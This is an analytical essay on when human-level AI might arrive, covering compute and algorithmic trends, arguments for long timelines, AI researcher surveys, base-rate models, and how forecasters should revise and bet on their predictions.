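The leading companies' computing power has also grown faster than the world total. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold a year. But a company can outgrow the world total only by taking a larger share of it. If a company with a tenth of the world's AI computing power kept growing fourfold a year while the total grew 2.5-fold, it would own all of it in about five years. Its growth would have to fall towards the rate at which the world makes chips long before that.

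Epoch AI is somewhat more optimistic about how long growth can last than Todd, who expects it to begin slowing after 2028. In a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI examined the potential bottlenecks to continuing the trend until 2030 and judged that each could probably be overcome.

Companies are still funding AI expansion, though doing so is straining their finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would need to use savings, borrow or sell new shares to expand further. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

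The German stock-market article *Anthropic Aktie auf Rekordhoch* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to buying about $895 billion of computing capacity. That would last more than 22 years at its current rate of spending, so the company must expect to spend much faster. The commitments are good evidence of what Anthropic believes about demand, but weaker evidence that the computing capacity will exist, because TSMC still has to make the chips and someone has to supply the electricity.

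Whether Anthropic can pay depends on its revenue, which grew 47% in the third quarter after growing 144% in the second. Even at the slower rate, revenue would grow 4.7-fold in a year, well above the threefold annual growth that would take the industry to $10 trillion in late 2030. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below its internal target.

### Algorithms and the size of training runs

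In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that complicate any forecast based on computing power. He disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and many with considerably fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the same day that much of the recent gain in capabilities came from better algorithms, not only from more computing power. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

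By Todd's figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023, so most of these Claude models used less than five times as much. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-4 would have reached about 2 × 10²⁷ by mid-2026. The comparison is imperfect because "most" leaves out some models, perhaps the largest. A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But Anthropic has said that some of the models below 10²⁶ advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that the operations counted include reinforcement learning.

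Measurements of pretraining loss also show how much models can improve without better pretraining. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November. Kaplan compared them with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives the numbers in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*.

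| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss, yet their scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had better pretraining than o3 but scored 12 points lower.

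Pretraining then sped up again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI attributes most of this to long-term investments in research and computing, and a smaller part to automation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the loss curve is an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. If the curve is accurate, it supports Todd's view that one driver can keep progress going while another stalls.

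The size of the largest training run is now a poor guide to how close AI is to human level. Anyone who overestimated Claude's training compute has also credited hardware with gains that came from algorithms. The rate of algorithmic progress is in dispute. Todd uses the standard estimate of about threefold a year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. MIRI's figure measures the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability, which may be faster than progress at the frontier.

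A slowdown in compute growth should matter less if better algorithms account for more of AI progress. But that holds only if algorithms can keep improving without ever more compute for experiments. The table shows how much more slowly effective compute would grow if compute growth fell from fourfold to 1.5-fold a year.

| Algorithmic progress | Effective compute before | Effective compute after | Pace compared with before |
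|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year, unaffected by the slowdown | 12-fold a year | 4.5-fold | 61% |
| 16-fold a year, unaffected by the slowdown | 64-fold a year | 24-fold | 76% |
| Threefold a year, slows in step with compute | 12-fold a year | 2.1-fold | 29% |

Kaplan's figures make faster algorithmic progress more plausible, so the yearly chance of reaching human-level AI might fall only slowly after 2030. But McCandlish also stressed that computing power remains important to AI research and development. If algorithms advance only when researchers can run more experiments, the slowdown after 2030 could be as severe as Todd fears, even though individual training runs are small.

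Better data may account for some of what looks like progress in algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using publicly available methods and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so the balance could be different at the frontier. If companies increasingly use AI to generate their training data, some of this apparent progress in algorithms will depend on computing power.

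### Who expects it, and when

Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis has shortened his timeline for AGI. According to 80,000 Hours, he thought in autumn 2024 that it could come in as soon as ten years. By January 2025 he thought it was probably three to five years away, or 2028 to 2030. In June 2026 he said, "We're only a few years out now." That is consistent with his earlier range, but also with 2031.

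Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that "powerful capabilities" were two to three years away. A year later he said that if the exponential trend continued, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. That would be something like TED-AI, but the forecast depends on the trend continuing, which is much of what Todd's argument tries to establish. Yann LeCun, who has long criticized the idea that language models will lead to human-level AI, said in 2025 that AGI might be several years away rather than decades.

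None of these statements comes with a probability, and the company leaders have a commercial interest in optimism. Todd thinks they are too optimistic. Barring a major pause, he gives roughly a 40% chance that transformative AI will arrive in the next few years, and another 30% to a slower path on which it arrives before 2036. The remaining 30% includes a future in which AI gets much better at clearly defined tasks but cannot do long, ill-defined work, and life stays fairly normal for decades. If the first period ends with 2029 and the slower path's 30% is spread evenly over the following six years, his median falls around the start of 2032. Todd warns that his numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

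## The case that human-level AI is decades away

Todd's forecast allows for a future in which AI keeps getting better at clearly defined tasks but life stays fairly normal for decades. People who think this future is the most likely one make three main arguments. Some think today's AI lacks an ability that more computing power won't supply. Others think very capable AI may come soon but will change the economy slowly. The rest rely on base rates (how often comparable efforts have succeeded) or on surveys of AI researchers.

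### A missing ability

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that language models lack a working model of the physical world, lasting memory and the ability to plan. He thinks people and animals get much of their common sense from watching the world around them, and that text is a poor substitute. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to start a company that builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how a situation will change. In January 2026 he told the Financial Times that large language models were a dead end on the way to superintelligence.

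The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made a different objection in various forms since his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. He argues that neural networks do well on problems that resemble their training data and fail unpredictably on others. In his view, more data makes more problems familiar, but the weakness remains. Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. He has bet the policy researcher Miles Brundage that AI will be able to do at most seven of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027.

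Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, estimated in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI agents would need about a decade to work as well as a good employee. One reason was that they can't keep learning on the job, so an agent that a colleague corrects on Monday may make the same mistake on Tuesday. Another was his experience with self-driving cars, where going from 90% reliability to 99% took about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%. If a job requires 99.999% reliability, an agent that works 90% of the time in a demonstration still needs four such rounds of work.

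In the October interview, Karpathy described coding agents as little help with unusual code, but in January 2026 he reported that agents were doing about 80% of his coding, up from 20% in November. This shows how quickly one of the gaps could narrow, but it doesn't refute his ten-year estimate, which covered much more than programming.

Even taken at face value, Karpathy's decade ends in 2035, the year Lifland gave as his median for TED-AI in January 2026. LeCun has suggested several years rather than decades. Much later dates come from forecasters like Ege Erdil, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, whom Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes as arguing for multi-decade timelines. Erdil expects AI to gain the remaining abilities one at a time, each after a large increase in computing power, and he doubts that software research can advance quickly without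 more hardware.

Even if human-level AI requires something that current systems lack, that doesn't tell us when it will arrive, because the missing piece could be found next year. Many researchers seem to believe both that a breakthrough is needed and that AGI is close. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 people who had published or contributed to AI research. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 52% thought AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough. But 66% thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 18% must have held both views. The poll was small, and its definition of AGI set a lower bar than TED-AI. A system had to match a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including some outside its original training.

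A forecaster who expects human-level AI to take decades therefore also needs a reason to think the discovery will be slow. Todd observes that researchers have found a new driver of progress every year or two, which is evidence against a slow discovery, though he has only a few cases.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI had improved steadily across a broad range of text-based tasks, rather than in sudden jumps confined to narrow sets of them. If current AI lacked some general ability, one might expect it to improve at some kinds of work and stall at others. The study collected more than 60,000 judgments by experienced workers of how AI had handled over 6,000 tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, success rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the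 third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, AI will complete most text-based tasks 88–97% of the time by 2030.

That counts against the idea that whole areas of office work are out of reach, but not against Karpathy's point about reliability. The standard was "minimally sufficient quality", and the researchers chose tasks that a language model could attempt. Failures also compound, as in Todd's 20-step example. The chance that five such tasks in a row all succeed is only 53% if each has an 88% chance of success, and 86% if each has a 97% chance.

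### Capable AI with slow effects

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they call "normal" despite their enormous effects, and reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, quotes their forecast that the transformative effects "will be slow (on the timescale of decades)".

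Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, break the process into stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. Companies turn it into products, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters try the products, and eventually people and organizations change how they work to take advantage of them. Better models speed up only the first stage. If invention takes 5 years and the remaining stages take 20, doubling the speed of invention would bring the full effects forward by only two and a half years.

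Narayanan's favourite example of slow adoption is reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, quotes his figures, which came from OpenAI's Sam Altman. Before GPT-5 came out in August 2025, 7% of ChatGPT's paying users and fewer than 1% of its free users used these models on a given day. But the example also shows how quickly a barrier to adoption can disappear. Users had been choosing the model from a menu, and GPT-5 could switch to reasoning automatically. Within days, by Altman's count, the shares had risen to 24% and 7%.

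Narayanan and Kapoor's case does not depend on AI staying weak. Many readers adopted their view after GPT-5 disappointed them, but the pair wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that one product launch should hardly affect anyone's opinion of the thesis. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) still presented the thesis in its original terms in May 2026. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, points out that Narayanan has described a fairly near future in which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions to AI. Such a system might well count as AGI by RAND's definition. Someone could therefore accept Todd's date for the capability and Narayanan and Kapoor's for its effects.

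They do disagree with AI Futures Project about AI research. Narayanan expects even recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, to follow the usual pattern of slow adoption. AI companies look like an exception. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Claude now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI agent effort for every workday of human labor. These companies make the tools, know how to use them and don't need an outside customer's approval, so slow adoption in hospitals and law firms would do little to delay a Superhuman AI Researcher.

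Slow adoption could still delay TED-AI itself, as well as its effects. *Lab vs. Life* asks whether anyone can develop AGI in isolation from the real world. If AI can become an expert doctor or manager only by working with real patients and staff, then hospitals and companies that adopt it slowly will also slow its improvement.

### The economic evidence

AI is still a small part of the world economy. Frontier AI companies were earning roughly $100 billion a year in September 2026, which is less than a thousandth of world output. Narayanan and Kapoor's supporters are struck by how little has changed given how much AI can do, while Todd focuses on how fast the revenue is growing.

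Economists mostly expect even fast AI progress to have modest economic effects. Ezra Karger of the Federal Reserve and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) and 401 members of the public to predict US growth under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to 2030. The investment newsletter *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that respondents expected slow progress to add essentially nothing to growth and moderate progress to add only 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. They expected rapid progress to add substantially more, but only people in the AI industry predicted growth above 4% a year. The respondents were predicting the effects of a given level of AI, so we can infer little from low growth forecasts about when they expect AI to reach that level.

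NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports on two surveys from August 2026, one of 10,980 US adults and the other of 1,334 Anthropic employees. US workers expect AI to be able to do 28% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic's employees expect 75%. Among people who use AI at work, 26% of the US adults and 59% of the Anthropic employees said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI. Anthropic's employees may be more skilled with AI, more invested in its success, or in jobs that suit it better. The last explanation would support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, since most work isn't programming.

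The evidence on jobs is ambiguous. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that many economists blame rising graduate unemployment on high interest rates, and suspect companies of using AI to excuse layoffs caused by bad management. But they are starting to take seriously the possibility that AI will disrupt the labor market. At Anthropic, the junior share of new technical hires has fallen sharply, yet 95% of employees expected the company's headcount to grow within a year. So a company can automate much of its work and keep hiring, at least while it is expanding this quickly.

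This economic evidence does little to help us choose between short and long timelines. A forecaster who expects automated AI research in 2027 thinks the largest effects will appear first inside a few companies, so an almost unchanged economy in 2026 is consistent with that forecast. The evidence would be more informative if AI reached human level at most office work and the economy still barely responded.

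### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has run four surveys of people who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks them when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and of "full automation of labor".

| Survey | Respondents analysed | Response rate | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
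| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

Over eight years, the expected wait for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) fell from 45 years to 18. The December 2024 results were not published until September 2026, and the figures here come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

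Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues calculated the 2023 dates in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* from three pairs of a year and a probability given by each respondent. They fitted a smooth probability curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year when the average reached 50%. That year can differ from what a typical respondent believes. If 45% of respondents were sure of HLMI by 2035 and the other 55% were sure it would come after 2070, the combined date would fall after 2070.

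The forecasts also depend on the format of the question. Respondents who named years for set probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while the answers of those who named probabilities for set years implied 34 years. The commonly cited date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

An even larger gap separates HLMI from full automation of labor. HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since occupations are made up of tasks, full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet in 2023 the researchers' combined answers put full automation 69 years later.

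Sarma and colleagues attribute the later date to economic deployment, but respondents were told to think about feasibility, not adoption, in both questions. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. They note that only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about full automation also followed questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and another that asked respondents to name one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do. Someone who has just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract.

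In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander gives a simpler explanation, that many respondents had never thought much about the question and made up an answer on the spot. He compares them to people in a 2010 poll who were more willing to let "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". An AI researcher may know a lot about computer vision without a settled view on when machines will outperform everyone at everything. The gap shrank to 56 years in the 2024 survey, which is still more than three times the 18-year wait for HLMI.

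The surveys' record on nearer events is another reason for caution. Alexander found that the 2016 respondents had done well up to early 2023, with six milestones arriving earlier than their median dates and six later. The 2022 respondents did badly, with nine milestones arriving earlier than they had predicted and none later. They predicted that AI would not be good enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although it had reached that level in 2019. They also expected five milestones to take from four to ten years, but ChatGPT passed them about three months after the survey. The surveys' mathematics forecasts have also proved far too late.

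Alexander suspects that people choose a wait that sounds reasonable, whatever the year. He calls an extreme version Platt's Law, after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasters always seem to place transformative AI about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the median predicted date for a milestone moved three years later, half the shift that a constant wait would have produced. The predicted date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) no longer fits this pattern, because it has been getting earlier.

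It is hard to know whom the respondents represent. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) worried that researchers who care little about AI risk had ignored the invitation, although Grace and colleagues found similar response rates across most of the groups they could compare. The 2024 survey probably underrepresented researchers at frontier companies because those companies now publish less, which may push the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found academics more sceptical of explosive progress than people at frontier labs.

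The surveys are still the best evidence of what the wider field thought in late 2024, but they give limited support to a date decades away. HLMI also includes physical work such as surgery and wiring a house, so it should come later than TED-AI, which covers only cognitive tasks. The answers also predate two years of rapid progress. From October 2023 to December 2024, the HLMI date moved five years closer. At that pace it would now be about 2033, though the pace has been erratic and nobody has published a newer round.

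### Biological anchors and base rates

Before language models became useful, some forecasters modeled when human-level AI would arrive without extrapolating from the performance of existing systems. Grace and colleagues list several of these models, with median arrival dates ranging from 2052 to after 3000.

The 2052 figure comes from "biological anchors", a method that Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Using biology as a guide, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI, then estimated when someone could afford it. One anchor is the computation a human brain performs as a person grows up. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, it performs about 10²⁴ in the roughly 10⁹ seconds it takes to reach age 30. At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed about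 10⁴¹ operations. She gave the most weight to estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network as large as a brain might need.

Training GPT-4 took about 20 times the 10²⁴ operations of a human upbringing, and the model was not transformative in Cotra's sense. This was no great surprise, because she had expected that machines might learn much less efficiently than children. Her larger error was to assume that better algorithms would halve the computation needed only every two to three years. Halving it every two and a half years gives a 16-fold saving over a decade, while the threefold annual improvement that Todd uses gives a saving of about 59,000-fold.

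In 2022, Cotra moved her median to 2040. She now works at METR, and in November 2026 Mother Jones quoted her saying that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". A naive extrapolation is not a median forecast, but she is clearly far from 2052.

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors", published by Open Philanthropy in 2021, use even less information about AI. In the simplest version, each year of research since the field began in 1956 counts as one attempt to build AGI. Davidson gave the first attempt a chance of about 1 in 300, and after n failures the chance for the next attempt is 1/(300 + n). With 70 failures by 2026, the chance for 2027 is 1/370, or about 0.3%. The chance of AGI by 2100 is then 1 − 369/443, or 17%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the 2390s.

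Other versions count researchers or computing power instead of years, which raises the probabilities because both have grown quickly. But Davidson meant the method as a starting point, to be adjusted for everything else a forecaster knows. The formula gives the same probability after seventy years that end with AI writing most of a leading lab's code as it does after seventy years without progress. Davidson's later work, including the toy model that puts SAR in 2027, takes into account how AI research is going.

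## What each date commits a forecaster to

Forecasters who place human-level AI in different decades also disagree about 2027. AI Futures Project thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) will probably arrive that year, while anyone who thinks human-level AI is decades away should consider that very unlikely. If SAR arrives by the end of 2027, that will be much stronger evidence against long timelines than its absence would be against short ones.

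### Three illustrative forecasters

Ana, Ben and Carl are hypothetical forecasters. Ana expects SAR in 2027, Ben expects it around 2030, and Carl thinks it is decades away. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| Forecaster | SAR by the end of 2027 | SAR by the end of 2030 | SAR in 2028–2030, if it has not come by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60% | 85% | 62.5% |
| Ben | 15% | 55% | 47% |
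| Carl | 2% | 10% | 8% |

The last column follows from the other two. Ana gives SAR a 25% chance of arriving in 2028–2030 and a 40% chance of not arriving by the end of 2027. If it hasn't arrived by then, she should therefore give it a 62.5% chance (25/40) of arriving in the next three years.

Suppose a reader starts out trusting all three forecasters equally. Under Bayes' rule, the reader multiplies the trust in each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The three forecasters gave probabilities of 40%, 85% and 98% that SAR would not arrive by the end of 2027. If it does not, Ana's share of the trust falls to 40/(40 + 85 + 98), or 18%.

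| What happens | Trust in Ana | Trust in Ben | Trust in Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR arrives by the end of 2027 | 78% | 19% | 3% |
| SAR does not arrive by the end of 2027 | 18% | 38% | 44% |
| SAR arrives in 2028–2030 | 34% | 55% | 11% |
| SAR does not arrive by the end of 2030 | 10% | 30% | 60% |

An early arrival would eliminate nearly all trust in Carl, but a miss would leave Ana with more than half the trust she started with. The reason is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one forecast than another. Ana thought an arrival in 2027 was 30 times as likely as Carl did, while Carl thought a miss was only 2.45 times as likely as Ana did. It would take almost four misses with that ratio to cancel out one early arrival.

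The imbalance comes from how confident each of them was. If Ana had said 95% instead of 60%, a miss would count against her by almost 20 to 1. So a sceptic who plans to declare short timelines refuted on 1 January 2028 needs to check the probabilities the forecasters gave. Most of those who expect SAR in 2027 give themselves a substantial chance of being wrong, so they should lose some credibility, but not all of it, if they miss.

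A reader who trusts all three equally should also expect the less informative result, which is that SAR does not arrive by the end of 2027. Averaging their forecasts gives a 26% chance that it does.

### What a 2027 date requires

Ana's forecast requires several things that Carl can deny. One is that today's methods are good enough, because there is hardly time to invent a new one, test it and train a large model with it. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project's blog that continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, would probably come shortly before AGI. He guessed that researchers might have mostly solved it by January 2029 or 2030. He now expects a SAR in 2027, so he must think either that continual learning will come sooner or that a SAR can do without it.

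Progress also has to continue month by month, not only on average over several years. In early December 2026, about 13 months remain until Ana's deadline at the end of 2027, and 49 until the end of 2030. A six-month lull, perhaps from a failed training run or a delayed generation of chips, would use up 46% of the time before her deadline but only 12% of the time to the end of 2030.

The precursors to SAR should be visible now. SAR is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder (AC), so Ana must give AC at least a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Most of that chance should fall well before December to leave time for SAR. AI Futures Project calculated in August that AC would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. If the leading companies still need their software engineers in autumn 2027, Ana should lower her 60% before the deadline.

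There is no room for a long step between AC and SAR either. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Halstead allowed for unforeseen delays by setting a minimum of six months between AC and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) in a quarter of his simulations. The group also began to count the time it takes to retrain a model with new algorithms. Delays like these barely affect a forecast for the 2030s, but if AC arrives in July 2027, a six-month step would push SAR into 2028.

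If these four requirements were independent, Ana would have to be about 88% sure of each one, because 0.88⁴ is about 0.6. They probably aren't independent, because methods good enough for SAR would also tend to keep the trends going. She can therefore be somewhat less sure of each and still reach 60%.

### What a date decades away requires

Carl has near-term commitments too. His 2% for SAR by the end of 2027 is the chance of AC by then multiplied by the chance that SAR follows in time. If he gives AC a 40% chance, he can give SAR only a 5% chance of following before the year ends. He therefore has to say either that AI won't take over coding soon, or that research will still need people long after it does. Either claim could prove wrong within a year or two.

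Epoch AI found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence before 2030 forecast faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. But some people have long timelines because they doubt that benchmarks measure progress towards human-level AI. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, Erdil's company.

A forecaster with those doubts can consistently keep his dates even if AI scores 100% on every test, but he then needs to name something else that would change his mind. Sarma and colleagues think either of two developments would force people to revise the assumptions behind longer timelines: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If Carl disagrees, he should say so before either one happens.

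Narayanan and Kapoor expect capable AI soon but slow effects. A sudden jump in economic growth by 2030 would refute this view, but the arrival of SAR in 2027 wouldn't if hospitals, law firms and factories changed slowly afterwards.

### Hazard rates and long tails

A hazard rate is the chance that a milestone arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived before. Carl's hazard rate is 2% for 2027 and averages about 3% a year for 2028–2030. Ben's rises from 15% to about 19%, which fits the view that computing power and research are building towards a peak around 2030. Ana's falls from 60% to about 28%, which is reasonable because if 2027 ends without SAR, something her forecast required was probably false.

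Real forecasts often have falling hazard rates and a long right tail, meaning a sizeable chance of a date much later than the median. In August, for example, Halstead gave AC a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, and the group's chart shows his 10%, 50% and 90% dates. These five points imply the following hazard rates.

| Period | Chance of AC by the end of the period | Chance during the period, if not before | Average hazard rate per year |
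|---|---|---|---|
| January 2027 to January 2029 | 50% | 44% | 25% |
| January 2029 to January 2030 | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| January 2030 to January 2035 | 80% | 50% | 13% |
| January 2035 to January 2050 | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |

Halstead has moved to nearer dates since August, but his forecast from that month shows how much later a median can become without the forecaster changing his mind. His median was January 2029, and he put a 40% chance on AC not arriving by January 2030. Half of that 40% fell before January 2035. If AC had still not arrived in January 2030, one year after his median, his new median would be January 2035, six years later than the original.

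Kokotajlo's August forecast had a much shorter tail, with a 90% chance of AC by April 2030. If that month passed without AC, an outcome he considered only 10% likely would have occurred. Lifland's median was January 2030, so his forecast implied a nearly 50% chance of the same outcome.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should make the group's AC forecast more certain. One of the forecasters answered that on average it should, but it could easily do the opposite. If AC looked nearer, they would probably become more confident. If it looked further away, the uncertainty would spread over more years, partly because computing power and the number of researchers should be growing more slowly by then.

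### When a revision is learning

A coherent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities he might hold later, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is. If Ben knew that next year's evidence would make him say 60% for SAR by 2030, he should say 60% today. But he can still think that one direction of revision is more likely than the other. He gives SAR a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If it arrives by then, his 55% for 2030 will rise to 100%. If it doesn't, and he learns nothing else, his 55% will fall to 47%. The weighted average is 0.15 × 100% + 0.85 × 47%, or 55%. So he'll probably revise down by 8 points, but the smaller chance of revising up by 45 points balances that.

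This rule applies to probabilities, not medians. Halstead could have predicted in August that AC's failure to appear would move his median later by much more than good news would move it earlier. A median that keeps slipping is therefore weak evidence of bad faith. Repeated shifts in the same direction in a forecaster's probability for a fixed year, such as 2030, are better evidence.

AI Futures Project moved its dates later in 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. It announced the first of the 2026 revisions with the line "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time, so the run is not suspicious by itself.

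Sarma and colleagues report that across the wider field, surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over about five years, and they think this agreement strengthens the signal. But if the pattern is reliable enough to predict the next revision, forecasters are reacting too slowly, and readers should assume earlier dates than the published ones. The three methods also respond to the same AI progress, so their agreement could reflect one large surprise rather than three separate pieces of evidence.

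Suppose 2027 ends without SAR and Ana says there is a 60% chance of it in 2028. Her original numbers implied about 28%. To justify the increase, she needs evidence that is about four times as likely if SAR is coming in 2028 as if it isn't. The arrival of AC in late 2027 might be enough. Without such evidence, she has only moved the deadline, and doing so every year would make her forecast impossible to refute.

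Carl could evade a result by changing the milestone. If a company dismissed its human researchers, for example, he might reply that what its AI does isn't really research. That would be fair if he had set that standard beforehand, but not if he had accepted the usual definition of SAR until somebody met it.

One reader told AI Futures Project that they trusted the group less because its forecast appeared to have moved from 2027 to 2031. The reader had made the common mistake of comparing the year in the scenario's title with a later median. But they also asked whether anyone could test the new forecast before AC arrived or 2031 ended, and wanted named forecasters to bet on smaller milestones. This is a good request, because a forecaster who has published the uplift they expect next spring, and how fast it should be doubling, can learn from an error long before the main date.

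The most serious suspicion about AI forecasts is that the predicted date always stays the same distance away. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined this in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), using 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, dating back to the mid-twentieth century. More than a third of the predicted dates were 15 to 25 years ahead, and old predictions that had already failed looked much like recent ones. They found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just before they would otherwise die. They also reported that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, but Katja Grace later traced this result to an error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

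It can be reasonable to keep forecasting human-level AI the same number of years away. Someone who thinks it has the same 3.4% chance of arriving every year will always have a median 20 years away, and ten years without it should hardly trouble them, since they gave that a 71% chance. This defense is much weaker for near dates. A median that is always two years away implies a 29% chance each year, which leaves only a 3% chance of ten years without it. Even forecasters who keep their median 20 years away for decades have learned nothing from the research in that time about how much work remained.

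### Bets

People sometimes test whether forecasters believe their own numbers by asking them to bet. An ordinary bet doesn't work well for AI, because someone who expects AI to kill everyone or make everyone rich would have little use for the winnings. The solution is for the sceptic to pay the forecaster now, and for the forecaster to pay the sceptic later if the forecast turns out to be wrong.

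Suppose Carl gives Ana $100 now, and she agrees to pay him $150 at the start of 2028 if SAR hasn't arrived. Ana thinks she has a 40% chance of having to pay, so she expects to repay $60 on average and come out $40 ahead. Carl thinks he has a 98% chance of collecting, so he expects to receive $147 on average and come out $47 ahead. Ignoring interest, any repayment between $102 and $250 should appeal to both of them.

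If they refused every repayment in that range, we might wonder whether they believed their forecasts, but they could have other reasons to refuse. Carl may doubt that Ana will pay, or Ana may not want a debt due in a year when she could also have lost her job. Stakes small enough to avoid these problems may not be worth the trouble. So agreeing to bet is better evidence that someone believes a forecast than refusing is that they don't. Agreeing is still evidence only of sincerity, since a sincere forecaster can be wrong.

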